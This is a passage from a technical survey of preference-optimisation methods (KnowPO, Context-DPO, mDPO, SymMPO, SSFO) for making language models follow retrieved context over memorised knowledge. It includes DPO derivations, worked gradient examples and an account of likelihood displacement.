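| Baichuan2-7B | RGB | −22.0 | +6.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | KNOT | −21.7 | +5.4 |
| Llama2-13B | SQuAD 2.0 | −14.8 | +5.7 |
| Llama2-13B | RGB | −13.5 | +5.0 |
| Llama2-13B | KNOT | −26.3 | +8.0 |

These effects were large enough that preference training on badly matched pairs left adherence lower than SFT alone in all six cases. SFT alone gave 71.09 percent for Baichuan2-7B on SQuAD 2.0.

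Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to answer length, since memory answers tended to be wordy and context answers short, so a preference for long answers became a preference for memory. This explanation fits the irrelevant-context pairs, where the memory answer is chosen. It fits the ignorance pairs less well, because rejecting the wordy memory answer should push the model towards shorter answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report lengths for each type of pair, so it is hard to tell why the irrelevant-context pairs had the stronger effect.

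The rewriting may also have changed more than the lengths. The standard openings state whether the documents answer the question, which could help a model choose its source. The experiment is strong evidence that the wording of the pairs matters, but it doesn't show that length is the only reason.

### Choosing the mix of pairs

Zhang and colleagues also adjust the ratio of ignorance pairs to irrelevant-context pairs. In the experiment that showed the trade-off between adherence and noise robustness, they tried ratios of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 with Baichuan2-7B on SQuAD 2.0.

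As the ratio rose above 1, adherence improved more and more slowly while noise robustness fell faster. Below 1, the reverse happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose equal numbers, which improved both scores compared with SFT alone.

The earlier calculation suggests why the ratio has this effect. If there are r ignorance pairs for every irrelevant-context pair, the leaning that minimises the loss is b = log r. At a ratio of 5, b is about 1.6 and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.45, even though the model is no better at judging its documents. A ratio of 0.2 gives an equally strong leaning towards memory. A leaning alone lowers the loss at every ratio except 1. Real models can learn more than a leaning, and both scores rose at 1:1, which suggests that Baichuan2-7B did get somewhat better at telling the contexts apart.

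Equal numbers are a sensible default, but not the best choice for every system. If a search system nearly always finds a relevant document, a developer might accept lower noise robustness for higher adherence. The study covers only one model and one dataset, and it used the same SQuAD test questions as some of Zhang and colleagues' main results. RGB and KNOT provide a more independent check on the final method, but not on the choice of ratio.

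### How Context-DPO builds its pairs

Bi and colleagues start from facts instead of passages. They use Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (*Gully Boy*, country of origin, India). They select 41 relation types by hand and collect 30,295 triples about 5,042 well-known people, places and things. Triples can form a path. For example, *Gully Boy* is a film from India, and India's currency is the rupee, so the two facts together answer what currency the film's country of origin uses.

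To build ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues then make some of the facts false. The dataset has three parts with 6,000 questions each:

- **QA** questions need a single fact, which the context gets wrong.
- **MR** (multi-hop reasoning) questions need a path of two to four facts, one of which is false. In the *Gully Boy* example, the United States replaces India as the country of origin. The rest of the path then follows the real facts about the United States, so the context answer is the US dollar.
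- **MC** (multi-conflicts) questions also need two to four facts, but all of them are false. In one, the footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen of the United States instead of the United Kingdom, and the head of state of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

To produce the contexts, GPT-4 writes a description of each triple's subject in about 100 words, including the true fact. A program then replaces the true name, its aliases and its grammatical forms with the false name. Bi and colleagues start with true descriptions because a model asked to write about a false fact may ignore or contradict it.

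The replacement can introduce errors. In the altered passage about *Gully Boy*, the film is American and "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the program mistook the word "in" for the country code of India. The passage still describes a Hindi-language film about a rapper from Mumbai. A model that doesn't follow such a passage may be responding to its poor quality as well as to the conflict with its memory.

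The two answers in each pair are short chains of reasoning built from fixed sentence templates, one for each type of relation. The faithful answer follows the altered path, which for *Gully Boy* means that the film originated in the United States, whose currency is the dollar. The stubborn answer follows the true path to India and the rupee. In training, the faithful answer is the chosen one and the stubborn answer is the rejected one.

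This design avoids some of KnowPO's difficulties. Because both answers use the same templates, their length and style match closely without a separate rewriting step. One dataset can also serve every model, because the stubborn answers don't depend on what each model remembers. The drawback is that the stubborn answer is what a well-informed model would say, and the model in training might not say it. If a model doesn't know where *Gully Boy* was made, training it to reject "India" does little to correct its actual errors.

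A more important difference is that Context-DPO has only ignorance pairs, because ConFiQA has no irrelevant contexts. In every pair, the chosen answer follows the context and the rejected answer matches the real-world fact. The passages contain other details about their subjects, so the model still has to find the right fact. But no rejected answer comes from those details, unlike "Mark Kelly" in KnowPO, and no pair rewards the model for disregarding an irrelevant passage.

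A model can therefore satisfy every pair in Context-DPO by favouring documents in general. In the calculation above, the loss keeps falling as b grows. The model may learn to check whether a passage answers the question, but the pairs don't require it to. This suits Bi and colleagues' aim of making models faithful to the context they receive, but is much less suitable for a search system that often retrieves useless documents.

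### Comparing contexts instead of answers

KnowPO and Context-DPO both compare two answers to the same prompt. Another approach compares the same answer under two contexts. In the election example, training would make "Kamala Harris" more probable with the passage about Harris than with the passage about 1968.

This approach is attractive because the two sides of the pair differ only in the context, so a model cannot tell which is better from the answer alone. It may be able to when a pair contains two different answers, as with the unmatched lengths in KnowPO.

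Much of the work on this idea concerns models that answer questions about images, where the image takes the place of the retrieved documents. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that accepts images, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHalBench, which tests whether answers describe an image accurately, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The ordinary pairs had evidently taught it to prefer certain kinds of answer regardless of the image.

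To address this, mDPO adds a second kind of pair, which keeps the question and the good answer but changes the image. The preferred side has the original image, and the other has a cropped version with less visual information. Training on these pairs is called conditional preference optimisation. mDPO also trains on ordinary pairs and adds an "anchor", a loss term that discourages the model from lowering the probability of the good answer.

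The table shows how much each part contributed for Bunny-v1.0-3B. The right-hand column gives the percentage of responses on another test, Object HalBench, that mentioned objects not in the image.

| Training | MMHalBench score (out of 6) | Responses with invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO with image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
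| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor, and using both worked best. The biggest gain on MMHalBench was on questions that assume something false about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with ordinary DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. This category is the most like a knowledge conflict, because the model has to answer from the image rather than from the question's false assumption.

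Wang and colleagues found that 40.7 percent of responses contained invented objects when the worse image in each pair was random, compared with 27.0 percent when it was cropped. A random image is so obviously wrong that the model can reject it without using the image's details. KnowPO's on-topic documents serve a similar purpose to the cropped images, because a passage about the 1968 election is harder to dismiss than one on an unrelated subject such as cookery.

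*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that close contrasts work better. It compares contrasting images that a model generated from scratch with ones made by editing a detail of the original. The edited images were much more similar to the originals, and using them raised the overall score of every training method that compared images, usually by less than a point.

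### A problem with comparing across contexts

Comparing one answer under two contexts doesn't quite fit the theory behind DPO. That theory gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward with two parts:

r(x, y) = s(y | x) + β log Z(x).

The constant β controls how far the model may drift. The first part, s, measures how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. The second part depends only on the prompt and contains Z(x), a sum over all possible answers that is far too large to compute. This part cancels out when two answers share a prompt, because it is the same for both. It doesn't cancel when the prompts differ, but methods such as mDPO leave it out of the loss anyway.

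Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, and Deng and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice. Models trained by comparing one answer under two images scored 1.97 points lower than those trained with ordinary DPO when the contrasting images were generated from scratch, and 0.56 points lower when they were edited. The missing term may explain the lower scores, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because the two kinds of pair also train the model to do different things.

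This need not contradict the mDPO results, because Wang and colleagues added image pairs to ordinary pairs, whereas this test compared one kind with the other. Deng and colleagues also ran mDPO, and it beat ordinary DPO by 0.16 to 1.62 points with both of their models and both sets of images. Comparing contexts therefore looks more useful as a supplement to comparing answers than as a substitute for it, although some of mDPO's advantage comes from the anchor.

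### How reversed pairs combine the two comparisons

Liu and colleagues' own method, SymMPO, contrasts images without comparing across prompts. They take two similar images, c and c′, and a good answer for each, y and y′. The model should prefer y to y′ when given c, and y′ to y when given c′. Each comparison involves only one image, so the troublesome term cancels.

These reversed pairs also contain the other kind of comparison. Adding the two margins and rearranging the terms gives

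[s(y | c) − s(y′ | c)] + [s(y′ | c′) − s(y | c′)] = [s(y | c) − s(y | c′)] + [s(y′ | c′) − s(y′ | c)].

The left side compares two answers under each context, while the right side compares each answer under two contexts. Increasing one total necessarily increases the other, so a model that learns from the reversed pairs also learns to make each answer depend on its context.

*IOPO* (2024) applies the same idea to text instructions instead of images. It takes two instructions and the right response to each, then trains the model to prefer the group of matched pairs to the group of mismatched ones. Each instruction appears once in each group, so the terms that depend only on the prompt cancel here too.

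KnowPO has part of this structure. If the training data include the same question with both kinds of context, the margins of the ignorance pair and the irrelevant-context pair add up to

[s(Harris | c) − s(Biden | c)] + [s(Biden | c′) − s(Humphrey | c′)],

where c is the passage about Harris and c′ the one about 1968. The two middle terms compare "Joe Biden" under two contexts, and training pushes its probability up with the irrelevant passage and down with the conflicting one. The reversal applies only to the memory answer, since "Harris" and "Humphrey" each appear with just one passage. Context-DPO has no such reversal, because its stubborn answers are always the ones to avoid.

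SymMPO also penalises any difference in size between the two margins, so that the model doesn't learn one preference much more strongly than the other. KnowPO's equal mix of pairs has a similar aim, but it controls the number of examples, not how strongly the model learns from each.

Deng and colleagues instead solve the problem by putting both images into one prompt and telling the model which one to answer from, so the prompt is the same for both answers. Their method had the best overall score in all four of their main comparisons, by 0.26 to 1.24 points.

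### Pairs that change both the answer and the context

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, trained models to translate a sentence either by itself or with the preceding text as context. The preceding text improves some translations and worsens others, so the problem is similar to that of a model given retrieved documents of uneven quality.

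For each sentence, the model produces two translations without context and two with it. COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, scores all four. Ordinary pairs compare the better and worse translations from the same input. Cross-condition pairs compare the best of the four with both translations from the other input. If the best translation was produced with context, training makes it more probable given the context than either of the other two is given the sentence alone.

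A cross-condition pair changes both the translation and the input, so unlike mDPO's image pairs, it doesn't isolate the effect of context. The loss also compares probabilities across inputs directly, without a reference model. Li and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that the same model produces both probabilities and that their typical sizes are close.

Adding the cross-condition pairs brought a small improvement. For Qwen3-8B translating with context into six languages, the average COMET score was 88.06 with both kinds of pair, 87.85 with ordinary pairs alone and 87.72 with cross-condition pairs alone. Supervised training that included the same additional data gave 87.19. COMET scores were also used to select the pairs, so they may favour models trained on them, but GPT-5 as a judge also judged the full method better than a supervised baseline.

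Li and colleagues then tested whether the model could ignore useless context. They selected sentences for which GPT-5 judged the preceding text important, and replaced that text with random sentences from other documents. On transcripts of talks, the score on a document-level version of COMET rose from 78.06 without context to 78.70 with the right context, and fell only to 78.02 with random context. Random sentences are easy to ignore, however, so the test is more like KnowPO's documents on other topics than its harder ones on the same topic.

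## What does the preference loss add to the supervised loss?

SFT raises the probability of a target answer, and every other answer loses probability as a side effect. DPO also lowers the probability of a specific wrong answer given in the training data, so it can train a model directly against answering from memory when a document disagrees. However, the right answer can also lose probability during DPO training, a problem that SFT largely avoids.

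### From rewards to pairs of answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical reward. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point. The goal is to maximise

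E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt, which here includes the question and its context, and y is an answer.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives it.
- E is the average over prompts and over the answers that the model in training generates.
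- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.
- β is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving.

For any given reward, the model that best meets this goal is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It starts from the reference model's probabilities and boosts the answers with high rewards. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

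r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of choices between two options. It sets the probability that people prefer a chosen answer y_w to a rejected answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both answers have the same prompt, so the subtraction removes β log Z(x). With the model in training in place of π*, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where

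m = β { log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] }.

Here m is the margin from the earlier calculations, and −log σ(m) equals log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss doesn't need a separate reward model. KnowPO and Context-DPO don't need anyone to label preferences either, because the rule for building the pairs determines which answer is chosen. Since the data contain no disagreement about which answer is preferred, the loss keeps falling as m grows and has no minimum.

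### What remains when the prompts differ

If the two sides of a pair have different contexts, c and c′, the subtraction leaves β log [Z(c)/Z(c′)], which is zero only if the sums Z(c) and Z(c′) are equal.

Suppose that β is 1, and that the desired answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0. The reference model gives the desired answer, "Harris", a probability of 0.30 with the passage about Harris, so Z(c) is 0.30e + 0.70, or about 1.52. It gives the desired answer, "Biden", a probability of 0.60 with the passage about 1968, so Z(c′) is about 2.03. The reward for "Harris" is 1 with the first passage and 0 with the second, a difference of 1. But the log ratios of the ideal model differ by 1.29, and the missing term, −0.29, must be added to get 1. A loss without this term gets the difference in reward wrong by an amount that varies from pair to pair. Deng and colleagues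 describe the omitted term as an uncontrollable offset for each training example.

Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot reveal a reward term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a term to the reward of every response changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model.

### SFT and DPO on a single token

The gradient shows how the two kinds of training differ. A DPO update moves the weights in the direction

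β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first term in the brackets is the SFT update for the chosen answer. The second is the SFT update for the rejected answer, with its sign reversed. The factor in front is a weight that depends on the margin.

Suppose the answer is a single token and, given the passage about Harris, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Harris" (the context answer), 0.60 to "Biden" (the memory answer) and 0.10 to "Kelly" (a distractor from the passage). The table shows which way each kind of training pushes the logits (raw scores). The values in the DPO columns still have to be multiplied by the weight.

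| Answer | Probability | SFT on Harris | DPO, Harris over Biden | DPO, Harris over Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 0.30 | +0.70 | +1 | +1 |
| Biden | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1 | 0 |
| Kelly | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −1 |

SFT raises the target's score by 1 − P, where P is the target's probability, and lowers every other answer's score by that answer's own probability. SFT on "Biden" would push the scores by −0.30, +0.40 and −0.10. Subtracting these figures from the SFT column gives +1, −1 and 0. The last figure is 0 because both runs push the score for "Kelly" by −0.10.

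SFT therefore pushes wrong answers down, but only because probabilities must add up to 1. It pushes hardest on the most likely wrong answer, which nobody has to identify in advance. If this model had given "Kelly" 0.60 and "Biden" 0.10, SFT would have pushed down mainly "Kelly". DPO, trained on the pair with "Harris" preferred to "Biden", would still have pushed down only "Biden", because it acts on the rejected answer in the pair.

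A preference pair that targets contextual ignorance can make overinclusion slightly worse at first. If an update raises the score for "Harris" by 0.3 and lowers the score for "Biden" by 0.3, the probabilities of "Harris", "Biden" and "Kelly" become 42.7, 46.8 and 10.5 percent. "Kelly" gains half a point, although its score has not changed, because "Biden" lost more than "Harris" gained. An SFT step of the same size leaves "Kelly" at almost exactly 10 percent. A developer who wants DPO to correct overinclusion needs pairs that reject the distractor, like KnowPO's wrong-detail pairs.

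### When the push fades

The SFT gradient shrinks as the target becomes more probable, whereas the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin m grows. This margin measures how much the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one has increased since the start of training. The DPO gradient is weighted by β σ(−m), which is 0.5β at the start, about 0.12β when m is 2 and about 0.02β when m is 4. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

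Because the weight depends on how much the model has changed from the reference model, DPO can keep training on a pair that the model already gets right, and can almost stop on one that it still gets wrong. Suppose the reference model considers "Biden" a thousand times as likely as "Harris". When training has made them equally likely, m is β log 1000, or 6.9β. With β at 1, the weight is by then only a thousandth of its maximum. With β at 0.1, it has fallen only from half of β to a third. A small β is therefore better for overriding strongly memorised answers, although it also permits larger changes to the model.

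### Where the signal starts in longer answers

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the chosen and rejected answers open with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens are identical and cancel in both the margin and the gradient, so the preference loss provides a training signal only from the first differing token onward.

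Both answers in KnowPO's wrong-detail pairs begin with the same standard opening, so DPO gets its first signal from the name that follows. These pairs therefore cannot directly teach the model to use that opening, though ignorance pairs can, because their two answers open differently. SFT does train on the opening, which is one reason KnowPO has a supervised stage before preference training.

Identical words later in the answers don't generally cancel. In Context-DPO's example about *Gully Boy*, both answers go from a country to its currency, and the probability of the shared words in between depends on whether the answer has just named the United States or India. These words therefore affect the margin and the training updates even though both answers contain them. Deng and colleagues limit this effect in one part of their method by scoring only the words that describe the edited detail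 of an image.

After the chosen and rejected answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, so DPO pushes each rejected token down without pushing a better one up at the same position. In the single-token example, an update that only pushes "Kelly" down moves the scores in the direction +0.30 for "Harris", +0.60 for "Biden" and −0.90 for "Kelly". A step of 0.3 in this direction changes the probabilities from 30, 60 and 10 percent to about 29, 64 and 7, so penalising the distractor helps the memory answer, "Biden", and slightly hurts the right one, "Harris".

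*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and connects it to falling probabilities for both answers in a pair and to repetitive output. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also describes the effect, in which every response loses probability except the one the model is most confident in. That would be unhelpful in conflict training if the model is still most confident in the memory answer.

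The choice of rejected answers affects how serious this is. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a low probability. The weight on that example may not shrink enough to suppress the push against the rejected answer, which is then large and noisy. An invented mistake such as "Mark Kelly" may therefore do some harm if the model would never have made it. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which is about reasoning, cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The model's own answer from memory is a better choice of rejected answer because the model is more likely to produce it and it is closer to a near miss.

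### Why the chosen answer can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. If the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the ratio rises fivefold and the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during otherwise successful training. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

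To rule out complicated explanations, three models were trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement and requiring a one-token answer. In every setting reported, the probability of the chosen token fell by at least 21 percentage points at some stage of training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
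| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The first row is harmless. In the last, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

The earlier example with Harris, Biden and Kelly cannot produce this result because it treats the three scores as independent. In a real model, the scores are connected because they all depend on the hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and its score is the dot product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). Training on a pair shifts the hidden embedding in the direction W₊ − W₋, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected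 token's. The score of any other token z then changes in proportion to the dot product ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩, where W_z is z's unembedding.

Suppose the unembeddings are (3, 1) for the chosen token, (3, −1) for the rejected token and (−1, 3) for a third. Subtracting the rejected token's unembedding from the chosen token's removes what they share and leaves (0, 2). Shifting the hidden state by (0, 2) changes the three scores by +2, −2 and +6, so the third token gains most, although it has little in common with the chosen one. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the average change, weighted by probability, is 2.8. The chosen token's score rises by less than that, so its probability falls. The rejected token's probability falls faster, so the loss still decreases. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which favours the chosen token, but Razin and colleagues' experiments show that this isn't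 always enough to stop its probability from falling.

Pairs of similar answers also led to worse results in a realistic setting. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, even though the refusal was the preferred response in every pair that contained one refusal and one compliant response.

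### Which pairs are at risk

Pairs that are nearly identical are exposed to displacement, but the similarity that matters is in the model's hidden embeddings, not in the wording. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²,

where H₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer, H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and ‖H₊‖² is ⟨H₊, H₊⟩. The score is zero for identical answers and negative when the embeddings point in different directions.

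They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers consistently lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict these changes. The similar wording of Context-DPO's template answers therefore does not by itself show that they are at risk of losing probability.

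The CHES score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, because the longer answer contributes more terms to H₋. This suggests another explanation for KnowPO's poor results before Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths of its answers. In an ignorance pair, the longer memory answer is rejected, which raises the score and could make the context answer lose probability. In an irrelevant-context pair, the memory answer is chosen, so its length lowers the score and makes it less likely to lose probability. Together, these effects would reduce adherence and increase noise robustness, as happened in that experiment. The explanation is untested, but computing the scores would take only one pass over the data.

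KnowPO's design adds another source of displacement, because the memory answer is the chosen answer in pairs with one kind of context and the rejected answer in pairs with the other. Razin and colleagues also show that an answer's probability tends to fall if it is the rejected answer for other prompts.

The two main remedies are to add a loss term that supports the chosen answer, such as an SFT term or the anchor that Wang and colleagues use in mDPO, or to remove the risky pairs. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but larger shares brought the problem back.

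The two answers in a pair need not differ as much as possible. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) scores pairs by dividing the difference in quality between the answers by a measure of how much they differ overall. This measure combines the number of edits with the gap between the probabilities that the reference model gives the two answers. Across the paper's training sets, a set's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat ability.

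In the same study, LLaMA-3.2-1B won 14.2 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons before training and 22.8 percent after training on pairs of its own responses. When the chosen answers always came from one outside model and the rejected answers from another, it won only 10.3 percent, partly because it learned stylistic habits such as using emojis. These were chat tests without retrieved documents, but they support Zhang and colleagues' decision to standardise the wording of their pairs. The two answers in a pair should differ clearly in the source of their information and in little else.

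### SSFO: pairs from the model's own answers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, argue that displacement can be useful when the aim is to follow a document. Self-Supervised Faithfulness Optimization (SSFO) builds its pairs without human labels, a stronger model or planted falsehoods:

1. Take a question and its passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions.
2. Ask the model the question with the passages. Its response is the chosen answer.
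3. Ask the same question without the passages. Its response is the rejected answer.
4. Discard the question if either response is empty or amounts to "I don't know".
5. Train with DPO, with the passages in the prompt for both answers.

The two answers in each preference pair come from different prompts, but the loss evaluates both under the same prompt, so the normalising term Z, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. About 800 pairs are enough, compared with about 5,000 for Context-DPO. Training on 400 to 500 of the 800 gives 85 percent of the improvement.

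This procedure doesn't ensure that the two answers conflict. For example, when asked how to clean a computer screen, a model given the passages recommended a microfibre cloth and warned against paper towels. Without the passages, it recommended a soft or microfibre cloth and warned against liquids. SSFO treats the second answer as the rejected one, although nothing is wrong with it. The first answer also opens with "Based on the passages", so the pair partly teaches the model to use that phrase. Like Context-DPO, SSFO has no pairs that reward a model for ignoring a useless document.

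The contribution of rejected answers is especially clear in SSFO, where they have to supply almost all of the push away from memory early in training. SFT on the chosen answers alone would teach the model very little at first, because they are samples of what it already does. In the one-token example, a model that generates its own training answers would produce "Harris" 30 percent of the time, "Biden" 60 percent and "Kelly" 10 percent. Weighted by these frequencies, the three SFT updates cancel exactly. Tang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers more frequent, so in their case SFT would mainly have reinforced the answers the model already favoured.

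### Can displacement help?

During SSFO training, the chosen and rejected answers both lost probability, yet the models became more faithful. Tang and colleagues explain that the chosen answer is imperfect, because a model given a document still mixes in some of its own knowledge. A drop in that answer's probability is harmless if the probability moves to wording that follows the document more closely.

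They support this with the formula from Razin and colleagues, in which a token z gains in proportion to ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩. W₊ belongs to a token the model tends to produce with the passages, and W₋ to one it tends to produce without them. They expect tokens from the passages to align with W₊ and not W₋, and so to gain most. This assumption is plausible but unproven. The formula describes one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues warn that it is hard to say in general which longer answers will gain.

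The experimental support comes from MemoTrap, which asks models to end familiar sayings in unfamiliar ways. One prompt asks for a version of "If you want a thing done right, do it yourself" that ends in "right". After training, the requested word became more probable and the familiar one became less probable, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. The probabilities of other words hardly changed. These changes are in the desired direction, but DPO is meant to produce them with or without displacement.

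The fall in the chosen answer's probability is weak evidence, because some fall is almost unavoidable. An argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* applies here. If answers are drawn from the reference model, the average of log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. Any change to the model, good or bad, therefore lowers the average log-probability of its old answers. The argument holds only approximately for SSFO, again because of the sampling temperature.

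Tang and colleagues then modified the loss to encourage displacement. SSFO-λ multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a number λ greater than 1:

m_λ = β { log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] }.

This disrupts the cancellations that ordinary DPO relies on. With λ at 1.5, the pair that prefers "Harris" to "Biden" pushes the score for "Harris" by +1.15, the score for "Biden" by −1.20 and the distractor's score by +0.05. The loss also pushes down words that open both answers, because their pushes no longer cancel. Earlier work on a similar loss found that encouraging displacement could make a model's responses unreadable. Tang and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for Llama and Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. When they raised it from 1.0 to 1.5 in one experiment, the NQ-Swap score rose from 77.2 to 78.8 percent and the MemoTrap score from 74.8 to 76.5 percent.

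### How well SSFO works

The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer. NQ-Swap has passages with swapped names, and NQ-Open has ordinary passages.

| Model | Training | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 73.5 | 73.6 | 80.2 |
| | Context-DPO | 82.8 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| | SSFO | 81.2 | 76.3 | 84.4 |
| | SSFO-λ | 82.8 | 78.4 | 85.7 |
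| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4 | 54.2 | 82.3 |
| | Context-DPO | 82.1 | 55.3 | 83.1 |
| | SSFO | 84.2 | 57.7 | 83.9 |
| | SSFO-λ | 84.9 | 60.8 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.8 | 34.3 | 79.1 |
| | Context-DPO | 79.6 | 33.2 | 80.7 |
| | SSFO | 86.7 | 37.2 | 87.5 |
| | SSFO-λ | 85.5 | 46.9 | 90.3 |

SSFO improved every score using a sixth of Context-DPO's data. For Llama on swapped names, however, Context-DPO did slightly better than plain SSFO and matched SSFO-λ. SSFO-λ beat plain SSFO in most cases, usually by less than 3 points but by 9.7 for Mistral on MemoTrap.

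Smaller models gained more from SSFO. On NQ-Swap, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 65.8 to 79.7 percent and Qwen2.5-72B's from 81.8 to 87.5 percent. On MemoTrap, the smallest model gained almost 16 points and the largest only 0.4. Training Llama in English also improved its results on Spanish and Chinese passages by about 5 and 6 points, and did not reduce its ability to follow instructions.

The scoring is lenient, because a response counts as correct if any part of it matches the expected answer. A model can score well by copying a long stretch of the passage or by also giving the answer from its memory, which ConFiQA's rule would not allow. In one example Tang and colleagues present as a success, the question was what people often call cultural imperialism, and the trained model repeated the passage's opening definition almost word for word. But when GPT-4 judged the faithfulness of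 longer answers to everyday questions, SSFO raised Mistral's score from 52.1 to 80.6 percent, so the gains don't come only from the matching rule.

The comparison does not include a model trained with SFT on the same chosen answers. The SFT updates cancel out, which suggests that such a model would have improved little, but testing one would have given better evidence for the value of the rejected answers.

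### What rejected answers do over a whole training run

The explanations so far describe single updates, whose effects may change as training continues. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tracks the two halves of the DPO update through complete training runs. The positive half raises the probability of chosen answers, and the negative half lowers the probability of rejected ones.

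One study trained a model with DPO and recorded its final answers to a set of new prompts. It then used copies of the model saved earlier in training to calculate whether each half of the next update would have made those answers more or less probable. The calculation multiplies the gradient of the final answers' loss by the gradient of each half. For the full update, the results matched the actual changes in probability almost perfectly.

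With Pythia-2.8B, on prompts like those in the training data, the positive half accounted for nearly all of the model's movement towards its final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive half at first moved the model towards those answers while the negative half moved it away, and later in training this reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change on unfamiliar prompts. The opposing half was still useful, since removing the negative half early or the positive half late made the trained model win fewer comparisons on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half restrains the other, and that rejected answers may help DPO generalise to prompts unlike those in training.

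A version of DPO based on this result starts with only the positive half, which amounts to weighted SFT on the chosen answers, and gradually shifts to only the negative half. It beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval with Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B.

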